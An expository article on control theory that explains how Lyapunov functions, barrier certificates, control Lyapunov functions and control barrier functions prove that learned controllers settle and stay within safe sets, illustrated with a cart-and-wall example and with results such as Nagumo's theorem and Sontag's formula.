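# Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates for proving the stability and safety of learned controllers

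## Stability, safety and the learned controller

Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates are tools from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with steering systems such as aircraft, robots and power grids. Both assign a number to every condition the system can be in. If a Lyapunov function's value falls along every possible motion, the system comes to rest where its designers want it. If no possible motion takes a barrier certificate's value across a fixed threshold, the system stays out of the conditions the designers have forbidden. Engineers call both functions certificates because anyone can check them point by point without running the system.

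Much of the recent interest in certificates comes from learned controllers. A learned controller, or policy, is a steering rule that a computer has fitted to data, and today it is usually a neural network. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the network towards actions that earn a higher numerical reward. These controllers can perform impressively on hard tasks, but Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) point out in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that they are less transparent and come without guarantees of safety or stability.

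### The system and its controller

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the input, fixes how it moves next. For a vehicle it might hold position, heading and speed. The input u is whatever the controller may choose, such as a force or a steering angle. Writing x for the state and x' for its rate of change over time, most of the theory concerns control-affine systems, which have the form

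x' = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f describes how the system drifts when the input is zero, and g describes the direction and strength of the push from a unit of input. Both may depend on the state in complicated ways, but the input enters linearly. Many mechanical systems have this form.

A controller is a function π that picks an input for each state, u = π(x). Substituting it into the equation gives the closed loop, x' = f(x) + g(x)π(x), whose motion depends only on the state. A state where the right-hand side is zero is an equilibrium, and a system that starts there stays there. For the theory to apply, the closed loop must also be locally Lipschitz, meaning that within any small region the right-hand side changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in x. This guarantees exactly one trajectory from each starting state. Neural networks with the usual activation functions are locally Lipschitz.

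A cart on a straight track is about the smallest system in which all of this matters. Let x1 be its position, x2 its velocity and u its acceleration, so that

x1' = x2, x2' = u.

In control-affine form, f = (x2, 0) and g = (0, 1). The cart should come to rest at the origin, and there is a wall at x1 = 1. Suppose training has produced the controller u = -x1 - x2, which pulls the cart back like a spring and brakes it in proportion to its speed. A real network would also turn two numbers into one, but it would use thousands of weights, whereas this controller's trajectories can be worked out by hand. The closed loop has a single equilibrium, the origin.

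### Settling and staying inside

Asymptotic stability makes precise the idea that a system settles. An equilibrium at the origin is asymptotically stable if it meets two conditions. First, for every distance ε > 0 there must be a distance δ > 0 such that any trajectory starting within δ of the origin stays within ε of it. Second, all trajectories that start close enough to the origin must converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the origin. Dawson and colleagues use "asymptotically stable" for convergence alone and treat staying near the origin as a separate condition. Convergence doesn't guarantee staying near, because a trajectory can travel far from the origin before it converges.

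Let the safe set C consist of the states x where h(x) ≥ 0, for some function h. For the wall, the obvious choice is h(x) = 1 - x1. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) call C forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C for as long as the trajectory exists. They define the closed loop as safe with respect to C if and only if C is forward invariant.

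The cart shows that neither property brings the other with it. Under u = -x1 - x2, a start at position 0.9 with velocity 1.2 leads to

x1(t) = e^(-t/2) (0.9 cos ωt + 1.905 sin ωt), with ω = √3/2 ≈ 0.866.

The exponential factor drives the position and velocity to zero. The solution from every other starting point has the same factor, so the region of attraction is the whole plane. Yet this trajectory crosses the wall at x1 = 1 after about 0.09 time units, reaches 1.29, and comes back through the wall at about 1.47 time units. The equations don't include the wall, so the computed cart continues to its target, whereas a physical cart would have crashed.

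Without the brake, the controller is u = -x1. From rest at x1 = 0.6, the solution is x1 = 0.6 cos t, x2 = -0.6 sin t, which traces a circle of radius 0.6 in the plane of position and velocity. Any start inside the unit disc gives a circle of radius less than 1, so the cart never touches the wall, but it also never settles.

The choice of safe set matters even in this small example, because no controller can make the half-plane x1 ≤ 1 forward invariant. At position 1 with velocity 0.5, the cart is moving into the wall, and no input can prevent it because u affects the position only by changing the velocity. The unit disc, where h(x) = 1 - x1² - x2² ≥ 0, allows less speed the nearer the cart is to the wall, and it is forward invariant under u = -x1.

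### Liveness and safety

Lamport (1977) had made the same distinction for programs in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. Safety properties state that something will not happen, and liveness properties state that something must happen, such as a program terminating. Ames and colleagues apply these terms to control, classifying forward invariance as a safety property, because nothing bad ever happens, and asymptotic stability as an example of liveness, because something good eventually happens.

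Stability does not correspond exactly to liveness. The braked cart approaches the origin but never reaches it in finite time, so the good event has to be "comes within a given distance of the target and remains there", for every positive distance. The requirement to stay within ε is also a safety property, because a run that has once gone further has permanently violated it. Asymptotic stability therefore combines safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining Liveness* that, more generally, every property of infinite runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

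Under their definitions, a run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that follows can repair it. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good event may still happen. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, apply this to a neural controller for a spacecraft. A counterexample to safety is a finite trajectory that ends in a bad state, while a counterexample to liveness is an infinite trajectory that never reaches a good one. A test of two time units is enough to catch the cart going through the wall, but a log of the circling cart, however long, shows only that it has not settled so far. Determining whether it ever will requires reasoning about the equations.

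According to Alpern and Schneider, a safety proof rests on an invariance argument, and a liveness proof rests on well-foundedness, which means finding a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever. For systems that move continuously, barrier certificates are closely related to the invariance argument, and Lyapunov functions to the well-foundedness argument.

### What test runs leave open

Engineers usually gain confidence in a neural controller by running it many times. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) frames the actual task as proving that the trajectories from all initial states in some set meet the specification. It distinguishes this from falsification, the search for a single initial state whose trajectory violates it. Falsification is good at finding faults, but a search that finds none does not guarantee that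 the controller meets the specification, because any region of the state space contains infinitely many initial states and a finite number of tests covers zero volume.

Suppose an engineer tests the braked cart by releasing it from rest at a thousand positions between -6 and 1. Every run passes, because a cart released from rest overshoots the target by only about 16 per cent of its initial distance. Even from -6, it turns back just short of the wall. But these tests all start on the line x2 = 0, where the velocity is zero, and the unsafe starts lie off that line. The engineer therefore can't infer anything from the tests about the start at 0.9 with velocity 1.2.

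Even a denser and better-spread set of tests is not enough to establish that a learned controller is stable or safe, because many learned controllers can behave very differently when started from neighbouring states. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with a standard reinforcement learning method and changed the starting angle of its torso by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps the runs had clearly diverged, and their total rewards varied considerably. The paper measures this sensitivity by the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two neighbouring trajectories separate (despite the name, this is not a Lyapunov function). The exponent was positive for all three learning methods tested on the four more complex tasks but zero when the same simulated bodies received no control,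 so the learned controllers had introduced the chaos. On simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three methods gave negative exponents, so the problem is common but not universal.

A controller can score highly and still have a positive Lyapunov exponent, which means that small differences between trajectories tend to grow. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) reports a controller for a walking humanoid that earned about 920 of a possible 1,000 points while its exponent averaged 0.19. If that is a rate per step, a gap of 0.0001 between two trajectories would grow to 1 within about 50 steps of a 1,000-step run. Additional training with a reward for returning to a reference trajectory cut the exponent to 0.0034, which is still above zero.

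Additional knowledge about a system can extend a test result to untested initial states. One method that Manganaris and colleagues describe samples the initial states densely and estimates a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how quickly the outcome of a run can change with its initial state. If a tested run succeeds by a wide enough margin, so do all runs that begin sufficiently near it. The size of this region depends on the constant. In a chaotic closed loop, sensitivity to the initial state grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the required grid of tests soon becomes too fine to be practical.

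Statistical testing gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) describes a final test with a million independent random starts. If none of them fails, then with confidence 1 - 10^(-6) the failing states make up at most ln(10^6)/10^6 of the region, or about 14 in a million. This bound applies to the region as a whole. It does not locate the failing states or guarantee success from any particular starting state. It also holds only for starts drawn from the distribution the tester sampled, a limitation that *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) raises about simulation-based testing in general. Researchers still rely on sampled trajectories, largely because the alternatives require a lot of computation. *Two-Stage Learning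 of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) acknowledges that sampling "provides no formal guarantees", but on its hardest system, with twelve state variables, even a numerical check weaker than formal verification failed.

### From trajectories to inequalities

A certificate can prove stability or safety without following individual trajectories. It is a function of the state, and the closed-loop equations show directly whether it is rising or falling at each state. The proof must still cover infinitely many states, but the condition at each one is an inequality between known expressions, which can be checked algebraically for a whole region at once. The conclusion then applies to every trajectory in the region, to the extent that the equations describe the real system.

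The rate of change of a function V along the trajectories is its Lie derivative. By the chain rule it equals the gradient of V multiplied by the velocity of the state:

V' = ∇V(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) = L_f V(x) + L_g V(x) u.

The symbol L_f V stands for ∇V · f, the part due to drift, and L_g V for ∇V · g, the part that the input can influence. For the cart, take V = x1² + x2², the squared distance from the origin in the plane of position and velocity. Then

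V' = 2x1x2 + 2x2u.

With u = -x1, the two terms cancel and V' = 0 everywhere, so each trajectory stays on the circle where it began. This calculation covers all starts at once, without solving for the trajectories in sines and cosines. With u = -x1 - x2, V' = -2x2², which is never positive. No trajectory moves outwards, so the unit disc is forward invariant under the braked controller as well. The start that went through the wall was outside the disc, at distance 1.5 from the origin. It is less clear whether the same calculation also proves that the braked cart settles, because V' is zero whenever the velocity is zero.

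The sign of V' often gives too little information, and class K functions are used to relate the rate of change to the function's current value. A function α(r), defined for r ≥ 0, belongs to class K if α(0) = 0 and α is strictly increasing. It is an extended class K function if the same holds on the whole number line. Both α(r) = 2r and α(r) = r³ are extended class K functions. The function r² belongs to class K but not to the extended class, since it falls from 4 to 1 as r goes from -2 to -1.

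Suppose that V' ≤ -α(V) along all trajectories, with α(r) = 2r. Then

d/dt (e^(2t) V) = e^(2t) (V' + 2V) ≤ 0,

so V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(-2t), and V at least halves every 0.35 time units from any start. Reversing the inequality, h' ≥ -2h, gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(-2t) by the same calculation, so that a quantity which starts above zero can sink towards zero but never reach it in finite time, and the barrier condition makes use of exactly this.

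## How a Lyapunov function proves that a system settles

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion* in 1892, according to a University of St Andrews biography. The work contains his direct method, which proves stability from the equations of motion without solving them. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) translates the method's two central results. If a function V has a definite sign and its rate of change has the opposite sign or is zero, the equilibrium is stable. If the rate of change is also definite, trajectories that start close enough converge to the equilibrium.

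In present-day terms, let the closed loop be x' = F(x), with an equilibrium at the origin, and let V be a continuously differentiable function on a region D around it. Suppose that V(0) = 0 and that, for every other x in D,

V(x) > 0 and V'(x) = ∇V(x) · F(x) < 0.

Then the origin is asymptotically stable, and V is a Lyapunov function for the closed loop. A function that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere is called positive definite.

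### Why the inequalities are enough

To show that trajectories stay near the origin, let ε be any radius small enough that the ball of radius ε around the origin lies inside D. V is continuous and positive on the surface of this ball, which is closed and bounded, so V has a smallest value m > 0 there. Since V is continuous and zero at the origin, there is a δ > 0 such that V < m everywhere within δ of the origin. A trajectory that starts within δ of the origin starts with V below m, and V never increases along it. The trajectory therefore cannot reach the surface, where V is at least m, and stays inside the ball.

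Such a trajectory also converges to the origin. V decreases along it but cannot go below zero, so V approaches some limit c ≥ 0. Suppose c were positive. V is less than c in some small ball around the origin, so the trajectory could never enter that ball and would stay in the shell between it and the large ball. The shell is closed and bounded and V' is negative throughout it, so V' ≤ -γ there for some fixed γ > 0. V would then drop by at least γt after time t and eventually become negative, which is impossible. Hence c = 0, and V tends to zero along the trajectory. For any ball around the origin, V has a positive minimum on the part of the region outside the ball, so the trajectory must eventually stay inside it.

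The sets {x : V(x) ≤ c} are called sublevel sets. A trajectory can cross the boundary of a sublevel set only inwards, and the sets shrink onto the target as c goes to zero.

### A Lyapunov function for the cart

The theorem gives no method for finding V, as lecture notes from Caltech point out. The squared distance is not good enough for the braked cart, because its rate of change, -2x2², is zero at every state of rest. For linear systems, however, Lyapunov reduced the search to algebra. Under u = -x1 - x2 the cart obeys x' = Ax, where A has rows (0, 1) and (-1, -1). Try V = xᵀPx for a symmetric matrix P, with ᵀ denoting the transpose. Then V' = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, which equals -xᵀQx if

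AᵀP + PA = -Q.

Lyapunov proved that for any positive definite matrix Q this equation has a positive definite solution P if and only if the origin is asymptotically stable. Take Q to be the identity matrix I, and let P have rows (p, q) and (q, r). The matrix equation then amounts to three ordinary ones:

-2q = -1, p - q - r = 0, 2q - 2r = -1.

They give q = 0.5, r = 1 and p = 1.5, so

V = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2².

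Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, uses this function for a damped spring, which has the same equations as the cart. Completing the square gives V = (x2 + x1/2)² + 1.25x1², which is positive everywhere except at the origin. The rate of change is

V' = (3x1 + x2)x2 + (x1 + 2x2)(-x1 - x2) = -(x1² + x2²),

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The cart therefore settles. The cross term x1x2 makes the difference, because its rate of change contains the -x1² that the squared distance lacked.

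The function also gives a minimum speed of convergence. V lies between 0.69 and 1.81 times the squared distance |x|², so V' ≤ -0.55V. The distance from the origin after time t is therefore at most 1.62e^(-0.27t) times the initial distance. The exact solution decays faster, as e^(-t/2), so a Lyapunov function can underestimate the speed of convergence.

### Certifying a region of attraction

Neural controllers are nonlinear, and a quadratic V then usually works on only part of the state space. Suppose training had instead produced u = -x1 - x2 + x1³. Close to the target this is almost the same controller, but its pull weakens with distance and vanishes at x1 = 1, where a cart at rest would stay for ever. With the same V,

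V' = -(x1² + x2²) + x1²(x1² + 2x1x2).

The last bracket is at most 1.62(x1² + x2²). Wherever V ≤ 0.75, the completed square gives x1² ≤ 0.6, so V' ≤ -0.028(x1² + x2²). V therefore falls everywhere in this sublevel set except at the origin. No trajectory can leave the set, since V would have to rise, so the convergence argument applies to every start in it and the set is a certified region of attraction. It contains every start from rest within 0.70 of the target. The cart also settles from rest at any distance less than 1, so the certificate misses some states from which the cart settles.

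A negative V' at the starting state does not prove that the system settles. If this cart passes through the target position with velocity 3, V is falling at a rate of 9. But the cart still reaches x1 = 1 with a velocity of about 1.9, and beyond that point the controller pushes it further away. A theorem in lecture slides by Schmidt therefore requires a closed, bounded and forward invariant set on which V' is negative away from the equilibrium. A bounded sublevel set inside the region where V' < 0 meets this requirement.

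To certify the whole state space, V must also grow without bound as the state moves away from the origin in any direction. This property is called radial unboundedness, and Kellett traces its use to Barbashin and Krasovskii in the 1950s. Without it, a sublevel set may stretch to infinity. Course slides from KTH (2011), the technical university in Stockholm, illustrate the danger with V = x1²/(1 + x1²) + x2², which stays below 1 along the entire x1 axis. One system for which this matters is

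x1' = -6x1/(1 + x1²)² + 2x2, x2' = -2(x1 + x2)/(1 + x1²)².

Here V' = -12x1²/(1 + x1²)⁴ - 4x2²/(1 + x1²)², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But from x1 = 10, x2 = 1, the first coordinate grows indefinitely at about 2 per time unit, while the second decreases by only about 0.005 in total. V keeps falling but levels off near 1.99. The convergence proof fails because the trajectory is not confined to a bounded shell, so V' can shrink towards zero. The cart's quadratic V is radially unbounded, and under u = -x1 - x2 it proves convergence from every state.

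### Converse theorems

Converse theorems establish that, under certain regularity conditions, every asymptotically stable system has a Lyapunov function. A search for one can fail because the system is unstable or because the search did not include a function that works, so a failed search does not prove that the system is unstable.

The usual construction adds up how far the system still is from its target over the entire future. Let φ(t, x) be the state reached at time t from the start x, and define

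V(x) = ∫₀^∞ |φ(t, x)|² dt.

As the system moves, the integral no longer includes the part of the path already travelled, so V decreases at the rate |x|². For the cart, the integral is exactly 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2².

The integral does not always converge. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example x' = -x³, whose solutions approach zero so slowly that the integral of x² is infinite. Integrating |x|^(5/2) instead gives V = 2√|x|, which is finite but has no derivative at the origin. Integrating 2x⁴ gives V = x², which meets all the conditions. To avoid these problems, Massera in 1949 integrated α(|φ|), choosing the function α to suit the system.

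Massera's 1949 theorem assumed that the right-hand side F was continuously differentiable. Kellett reports that Kurzweil and Massera separately submitted stronger results in 1955. If F is continuous and the origin is globally asymptotically stable, an infinitely differentiable Lyapunov function exists. (For equations that depend on time, the stability must also be uniform in the starting time.) The weaker assumption matters for neural controllers because many networks are built from ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. Such a network has kinks, so the closed loop is continuous but not continuously differentiable.

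These theorems do not reveal what form V takes. Consider the system

x1' = -x1 + x1x2, x2' = -x2.

The function V = ln(1 + x1²) + x2² proves that the system settles from every starting state, but no polynomial can prove this. From the state (k, k), with k > 1, the system reaches (e^(k-1), 1) at time ln k. A radially unbounded polynomial would be exponentially large in k at the later state but only polynomially large at the start. For large k, its value would therefore increase along the trajectory, which a Lyapunov function's value cannot do. A computer search restricted to polynomials would find no global certificate, even though the system is stable. The integral construction doesn't help with the search either, because evaluating it requires computing the trajectories, which the direct method was meant to avoid. The guarantee is also weaker for equilibria that are stable but not asymptotically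 stable, which Kellett notes may have no Lyapunov function that depends on the state alone.

### Zubov's equation

A sublevel set usually certifies only part of the region of attraction. Zubov found an equation whose solution describes the whole of it. Replace |φ|² in the integral by ω(φ), where ω is a positive definite function. Under mild conditions, Liu and colleagues show, the resulting V is finite exactly on the region of attraction and tends to infinity at its boundary. No finite level of V therefore marks out the entire region. Rescaling solves this problem. Let W = 1 - e^(-V), and set W = 1 wherever V is infinite. Since V' = -ω, the chain rule gives Zubov's equation:

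∇W(x) · F(x) = -ω(x)(1 - W(x)), with W(0) = 0.

By Zubov's theorem, an open set around the origin is the region of attraction if and only if the equation has a continuous solution W on that set, with 0 < W < 1 away from the origin and W tending to 1 at the boundary. Away from the origin, W and ω must also stay above a positive bound. The region of attraction is then the set where W < 1.

For x' = -x + x³ and ω = 2x², the solution is W = x², since 2x(-x + x³) = -2x²(1 - x²). W reaches 1 at x = ±1, so the system converges to 0 exactly when it starts strictly between -1 and 1.

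Solutions this simple are rare. *Methods for determination and approximation of the domain of attraction* notes that the theorem also implicitly requires knowledge of the region it is meant to find. Because W is bounded, however, it can be extended to the whole space by setting it to 1 outside that region, which *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) emphasises as an advantage for numerical work. Researchers can then solve the equation approximately on a box of their choosing, for instance by training a neural network. *Data-Driven Domain of Attraction Estimation via Convergent Koopman-Zubov Approximation* (2026) works from data and obtains 1 - W, up to a constant factor, as the only function that a certain linear operator leaves unchanged. Someone must still check that an approximate solution decreases before it can prove anything. In many of their examples,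 Liu and colleagues could verify only levels well below the theoretical value of 1.

### Control Lyapunov functions

So far the controller has been fixed. A control Lyapunov function (CLF) is a positive definite function V that some available input can make decrease at every state other than the target. Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025), in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*, require only that some u satisfies L_f V + L_g V u < 0. Ames and colleagues also specify how fast V must be able to fall:

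inf over u of [L_f V(x) + L_g V(x) u] ≤ -γ(V(x)), for a class K function γ.

If the input has no limits, a large enough push can make V fall wherever L_g V is nonzero. The strict condition then needs checking only where L_g V = 0, and there the drift alone must reduce V. For the cart without a controller, V = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2² gives

L_f V = 3x1x2 + x2², L_g V = x1 + 2x2.

L_g V is zero only where x1 = -2x2. There, L_f V = -5x2², which is negative away from the origin, so V is a CLF. The squared distance is not a CLF, because its derivatives along f and g are both zero at any state of rest, so no input can make it decrease there.

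Once V and the state are known, L_f V and L_g V are fixed numbers (or, for several inputs, L_g V is a row of numbers). The stabilising inputs at x form the set

K(x) = {u : L_g V(x) u ≤ -L_f V(x) - γ(V(x))}.

This is one linear inequality in u. Wherever L_g V is nonzero, K(x) is a half-space, meaning all the inputs on one side of a flat boundary, or a half-line if there is only one input. For the cart at position 0.9 with velocity 1.2 and γ(r) = 0.5r, V = 3.735, L_f V = 4.68 and L_g V = 3.3, so K(x) contains every input below about -1.98. The learned controller applies -2.1, which is in K(x). Ames and colleagues state that any Lipschitz continuous controller whose value is always in K(x) makes the origin asymptotically stable. One CLF can therefore certify many controllers, and checking a learned controller at a given state means testing a single inequality.

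### Artstein's theorem and Sontag's formula

In 1983 Artstein proved that a control-affine system has a differentiable, radially unbounded CLF if and only if it has a controller that stabilises it globally and is locally Lipschitz everywhere except perhaps at the origin. If such a controller exists, a converse theorem gives a Lyapunov function for the closed loop, which is also a CLF. To prove the other direction, Artstein started with an input at each state that makes the CLF, V, fall. By continuity, the same input also works at nearby states. Artstein then blended these local choices using smooth weights that sum to 1. The blended input also makes V fall because the valid inputs at any state form a half-space (or the whole input space), so a weighted average of valid inputs is also valid.

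The theorem also rules out differentiable CLFs for some systems that can be steered to their target. Sontag describes one with x1' = (x1² - x2²)u and x2' = 2x1x2u. To move the state towards the origin, u must be negative on the positive x1 axis and positive on the negative x1 axis. A continuous controller must therefore output zero somewhere on any path between the two half-axes that avoids the origin, and the system stays still at that point. This means that no neural network with the usual continuous activation functions can stabilise the system.

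Artstein's construction doesn't give a formula for the controller. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied one. For a single input, write a = L_f V(x) and b = L_g V(x). Then

k(x) = -(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b if b ≠ 0, and k(x) = 0 if b = 0.

Substituting this k into V' = a + bk gives V' = -√(a² + b⁴). This is negative away from the origin, because a and b are never both zero there for a CLF. Dividing by b does not make k jump at a nonzero state where b = 0, because near such a state a is negative and k is approximately -b³/(2|a|), which goes to zero with b.

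Sontag derived the formula by treating each state as a separate one-dimensional linear control problem, z' = az + bu, and minimising the integral of u² + b²z². When b is small, this cost gives relatively more weight to the input, which keeps the input small. A simpler version with b² under the root also makes V fall but may be discontinuous at the origin. *Contractor-Expander and Universal Inverse Optimal Positive Nonlinear Control* (2026) derived a nearly identical formula for inputs that can only be positive, where b² is the appropriate term.

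Even with b⁴, continuity at the origin depends on V. The small control property holds if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that at every nonzero state within δ of the origin, some input smaller than ε in magnitude makes V fall. If V has this property, Sontag's controller is continuous at the origin. The cart's V has it, since u = -x1 - x2 makes V fall and is small near the target. *On continuation and convex Lyapunov functions* (2023) notes that the property can fail. For x' = x + x²u, the function V = x²/2 is a CLF, but at a positive x the input must be below -1/x, so the required input grows without limit in magnitude as the system approaches its target.

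At position 0.9 and velocity 1.2, Sontag's formula gives the cart an input of about -5.0, more than twice the braking of the learned controller. V falls at a rate of 11.9 instead of 2.25. The cart still hits the wall, because stopping within the remaining 0.1 would take an average deceleration of 7.2, and the formula's braking weakens as the cart slows. V does not depend on where the wall is, so making V fall faster cannot guarantee that the cart stops in time.

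## How a barrier function proves that a system stays within limits

A trajectory can leave the safe set only through its boundary, so the oldest safety proofs rely on the system's behavior there. In 1942, the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the condition under which a system that starts at any point of a closed set can remain in the set for at least a short time. The condition concerns the velocity at each point. A short straight step along the velocity may end outside the set, but as the step shrinks, the distance from its endpoint to the set must become negligible compared with the step's length. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated Nagumo's German paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*.

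For a safe set C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0} this turns into an inequality. If the gradient ∇h is nonzero wherever h = 0, then C is forward invariant if and only if

h'(x) ≥ 0 at every x with h(x) = 0.

Ames and colleagues, who give the theorem in this form, note that Bony and Brezis rediscovered it independently around 1970.

### Why the boundary is enough

The condition is necessary because a trajectory that starts at a boundary point where h' is negative leaves C immediately. To show that it is also sufficient, suppose first that h' is strictly positive on the whole boundary. A trajectory that left C would have a last moment with h = 0 before h became negative. But h is rising at that moment, so it must be positive just afterwards, which is a contradiction.

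If h' can be zero on the boundary, we add a small push ε∇h to the velocity. This raises h' by ε|∇h|², which makes it strictly positive on the boundary, so the pushed system stays in C. As ε goes to zero, the pushed system's trajectories converge to those of the original system, because the closed loop is locally Lipschitz. Since C is closed, the original system's trajectories also stay in C.

Requiring h' ≥ 0 on the boundary does not guarantee safety where the gradient of h is zero. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) gives the example h = x³ with x' = -1. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and h' = -3x² is zero at its only boundary point, x = 0, so the condition holds there. The system still moves through zero and leaves the set.

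The gradient of h = 1 - x1² - x2² is never zero on the boundary of the unit disc, so Nagumo's theorem applies. It confirms the earlier finding that the disc is forward invariant under the learned controller u = -x1 - x2, for which h' = 2x2².

### Barrier certificates

Nagumo's theorem tests a set that someone has already proposed. Engineers more often know where the system may start and which states it must avoid, and neither of these sets has an invariant boundary. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, therefore allow the boundary to lie anywhere between the two. Let X0 be the set of possible starting states and Xu the set of unsafe states. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function B with

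B(x) ≤ 0 on X0, B(x) > 0 on Xu, and B'(x) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

Any surface B = 0 that trajectories cannot cross outwards is enough, so the proof does not require computing which states the system can reach. If an unknown disturbance acts on the system, the last inequality must hold for every possible value of the disturbance. The method also covers hybrid systems, which switch between several sets of equations. Each set has its own function B, and a switch must not take the system from a state where the old function is at most zero to one where the new function is positive.

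The 2004 theorem does not require a nonzero gradient, and the cubic example is a counterexample to it. In that example, B = -x³, the starting states lie between 1 and 2, and the unsafe states lie between -2 and -1. The theorem's three conditions all hold, but x' = -1 takes the system from 1 to -1 in two time units.

A stronger version in the same paper avoids this problem by requiring B' ≤ 0 at every state, which B = -x³ violates. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced it for computational reasons. Every weighted average of two functions that satisfy the stronger conditions also satisfies them, so a convex optimisation program can search for a certificate directly. The weaker version constrains B' only at states that depend on B, so an average of two valid certificates may be invalid. For polynomial systems, the program searches for polynomials that are sums of squares and therefore cannot be negative.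 If the degrees are fixed, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

The cart's barrier function, B = x1² + x2² - 1, satisfies the stronger version for all starting states inside the unit disc and all unsafe states beyond the wall. Its derivative, B' = -2x2², is never positive.

Prajna and Rantzer (2005) prove a converse in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*. They consider a closed and bounded region on which some function strictly decreases along every trajectory. If X0 and Xu are also closed and bounded, a certificate of the stronger kind exists exactly when no trajectory within the region leads from X0 to Xu. They illustrate this with a graph of four nodes, whose arrows show the possible transitions. A certificate assigns each node a number that never increases along an arrow, with a higher number at the unsafe node than at the starting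 node. If no such numbers exist, the duality theorem of linear programming implies that one unit of flow can travel along the arrows from the starting node to the unsafe one, which gives an unsafe path.

The assumption rules out regions that contain an equilibrium, because no function of the state can decrease while the system stands still. If the system has a global Lyapunov function V, Prajna and Rantzer avoid this restriction by requiring B' ≤ 0 only where V lies between the lowest and highest values it takes on the initial and unsafe sets. The braked cart has such a V. The cart turns back before the wall from every start at rest between -6 and -0.1, so for any closed and bounded set of unsafe states at or beyond the wall, a single certificate covers all of these starts. The theorem does not provide a formula for the certificate, and the unit disc contains only a small part of these starts.

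### A Lyapunov function as a safety proof

A Lyapunov function already proves a kind of safety, since trajectories cannot leave its sublevel sets. For the cart, V = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2². On the wall, where x1 = 1, V equals 1.5 + x2 + x2², which has a minimum of 1.25 at x2 = -0.5. The set V ≤ 1.25 is therefore an ellipse that lies to the left of the wall and touches it at one point, so no trajectory that starts in the set goes through the wall.

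The proof is valid, but it leaves out some safe states. For example, a cart that starts at rest at x1 = -1 overshoots the target only to x1 = 0.16, but its starting state has V = 1.5 and so lies outside the ellipse. The disc where the barrier function h = 1 - x1² - x2² is at least zero includes this state, and the cart stays in the disc because h' = 2x2² is never negative. However, the disc excludes the state (-0.5, 1.2), which the ellipse contains. Both sets are invariant under the same controller, so their union is invariant too.

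Barrier Lyapunov functions adapt the Lyapunov approach to a given safe set. Like a barrier certificate, such a function separates safe from unsafe states, but it must also be positive definite. The controller has to keep the function's rate of change at or below zero throughout the safe set. Ames and colleagues object that this condition makes every level set invariant, when safety requires only one invariant level set. The system can never return to a higher level, even if that level is entirely safe.

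This matters most for the choice of input. Suppose the cart is at position 0.2 with velocity 0.2, far from the wall and moving slowly. V decreases only if u is below about -0.27. The stronger barrier condition, h' ≥ 0, requires u ≤ -0.2. Either rule forces the cart to brake, although it could safely accelerate for a while.

### The control barrier function condition

Checking h' only on the boundary would leave the controller free inside the set, but the controller would have to intervene at the last instant. Ames, Xu and colleagues point out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) that controllers built this way are discontinuous and may chatter, switching rapidly at the boundary. The first definition of a control barrier function, by Wieland and Allgöwer in 2007, required an input with h' ≥ 0, which is smooth but too strict.

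Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada found a middle way in 2014. They let the system approach the boundary, but at a rate that must shrink to zero as it gets there. Their version used reciprocal barrier functions, which go to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. One example is B = 1/h, with the condition B' ≤ γ/B for some constant γ > 0. Since B' = -h'/h², this is the same as h' ≥ -γh³, and integrating gives

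h(t) ≥ 1/√(2γt + 1/h(0)²),

which stays positive for ever. B may increase, and the system may therefore move towards the boundary, but it never arrives.

Infinite values are awkward for a program that has to run in real time, and a reciprocal barrier function gives no guidance outside the safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues therefore also formulated the condition for h itself. A continuously differentiable function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if there is an extended class K function α such that

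sup over u of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u] ≥ -α(h(x))

at every state of C, or of a larger set D around it. The safe inputs at x are then

K_cbf(x) = {u : L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ -α(h(x))}.

If ∇h is nonzero on the boundary of C, any Lipschitz continuous controller whose value is always in K_cbf(x) makes C forward invariant. This holds because h = 0 on the boundary, so α(h) = 0 and the barrier condition reduces to Nagumo's condition, h' ≥ 0.

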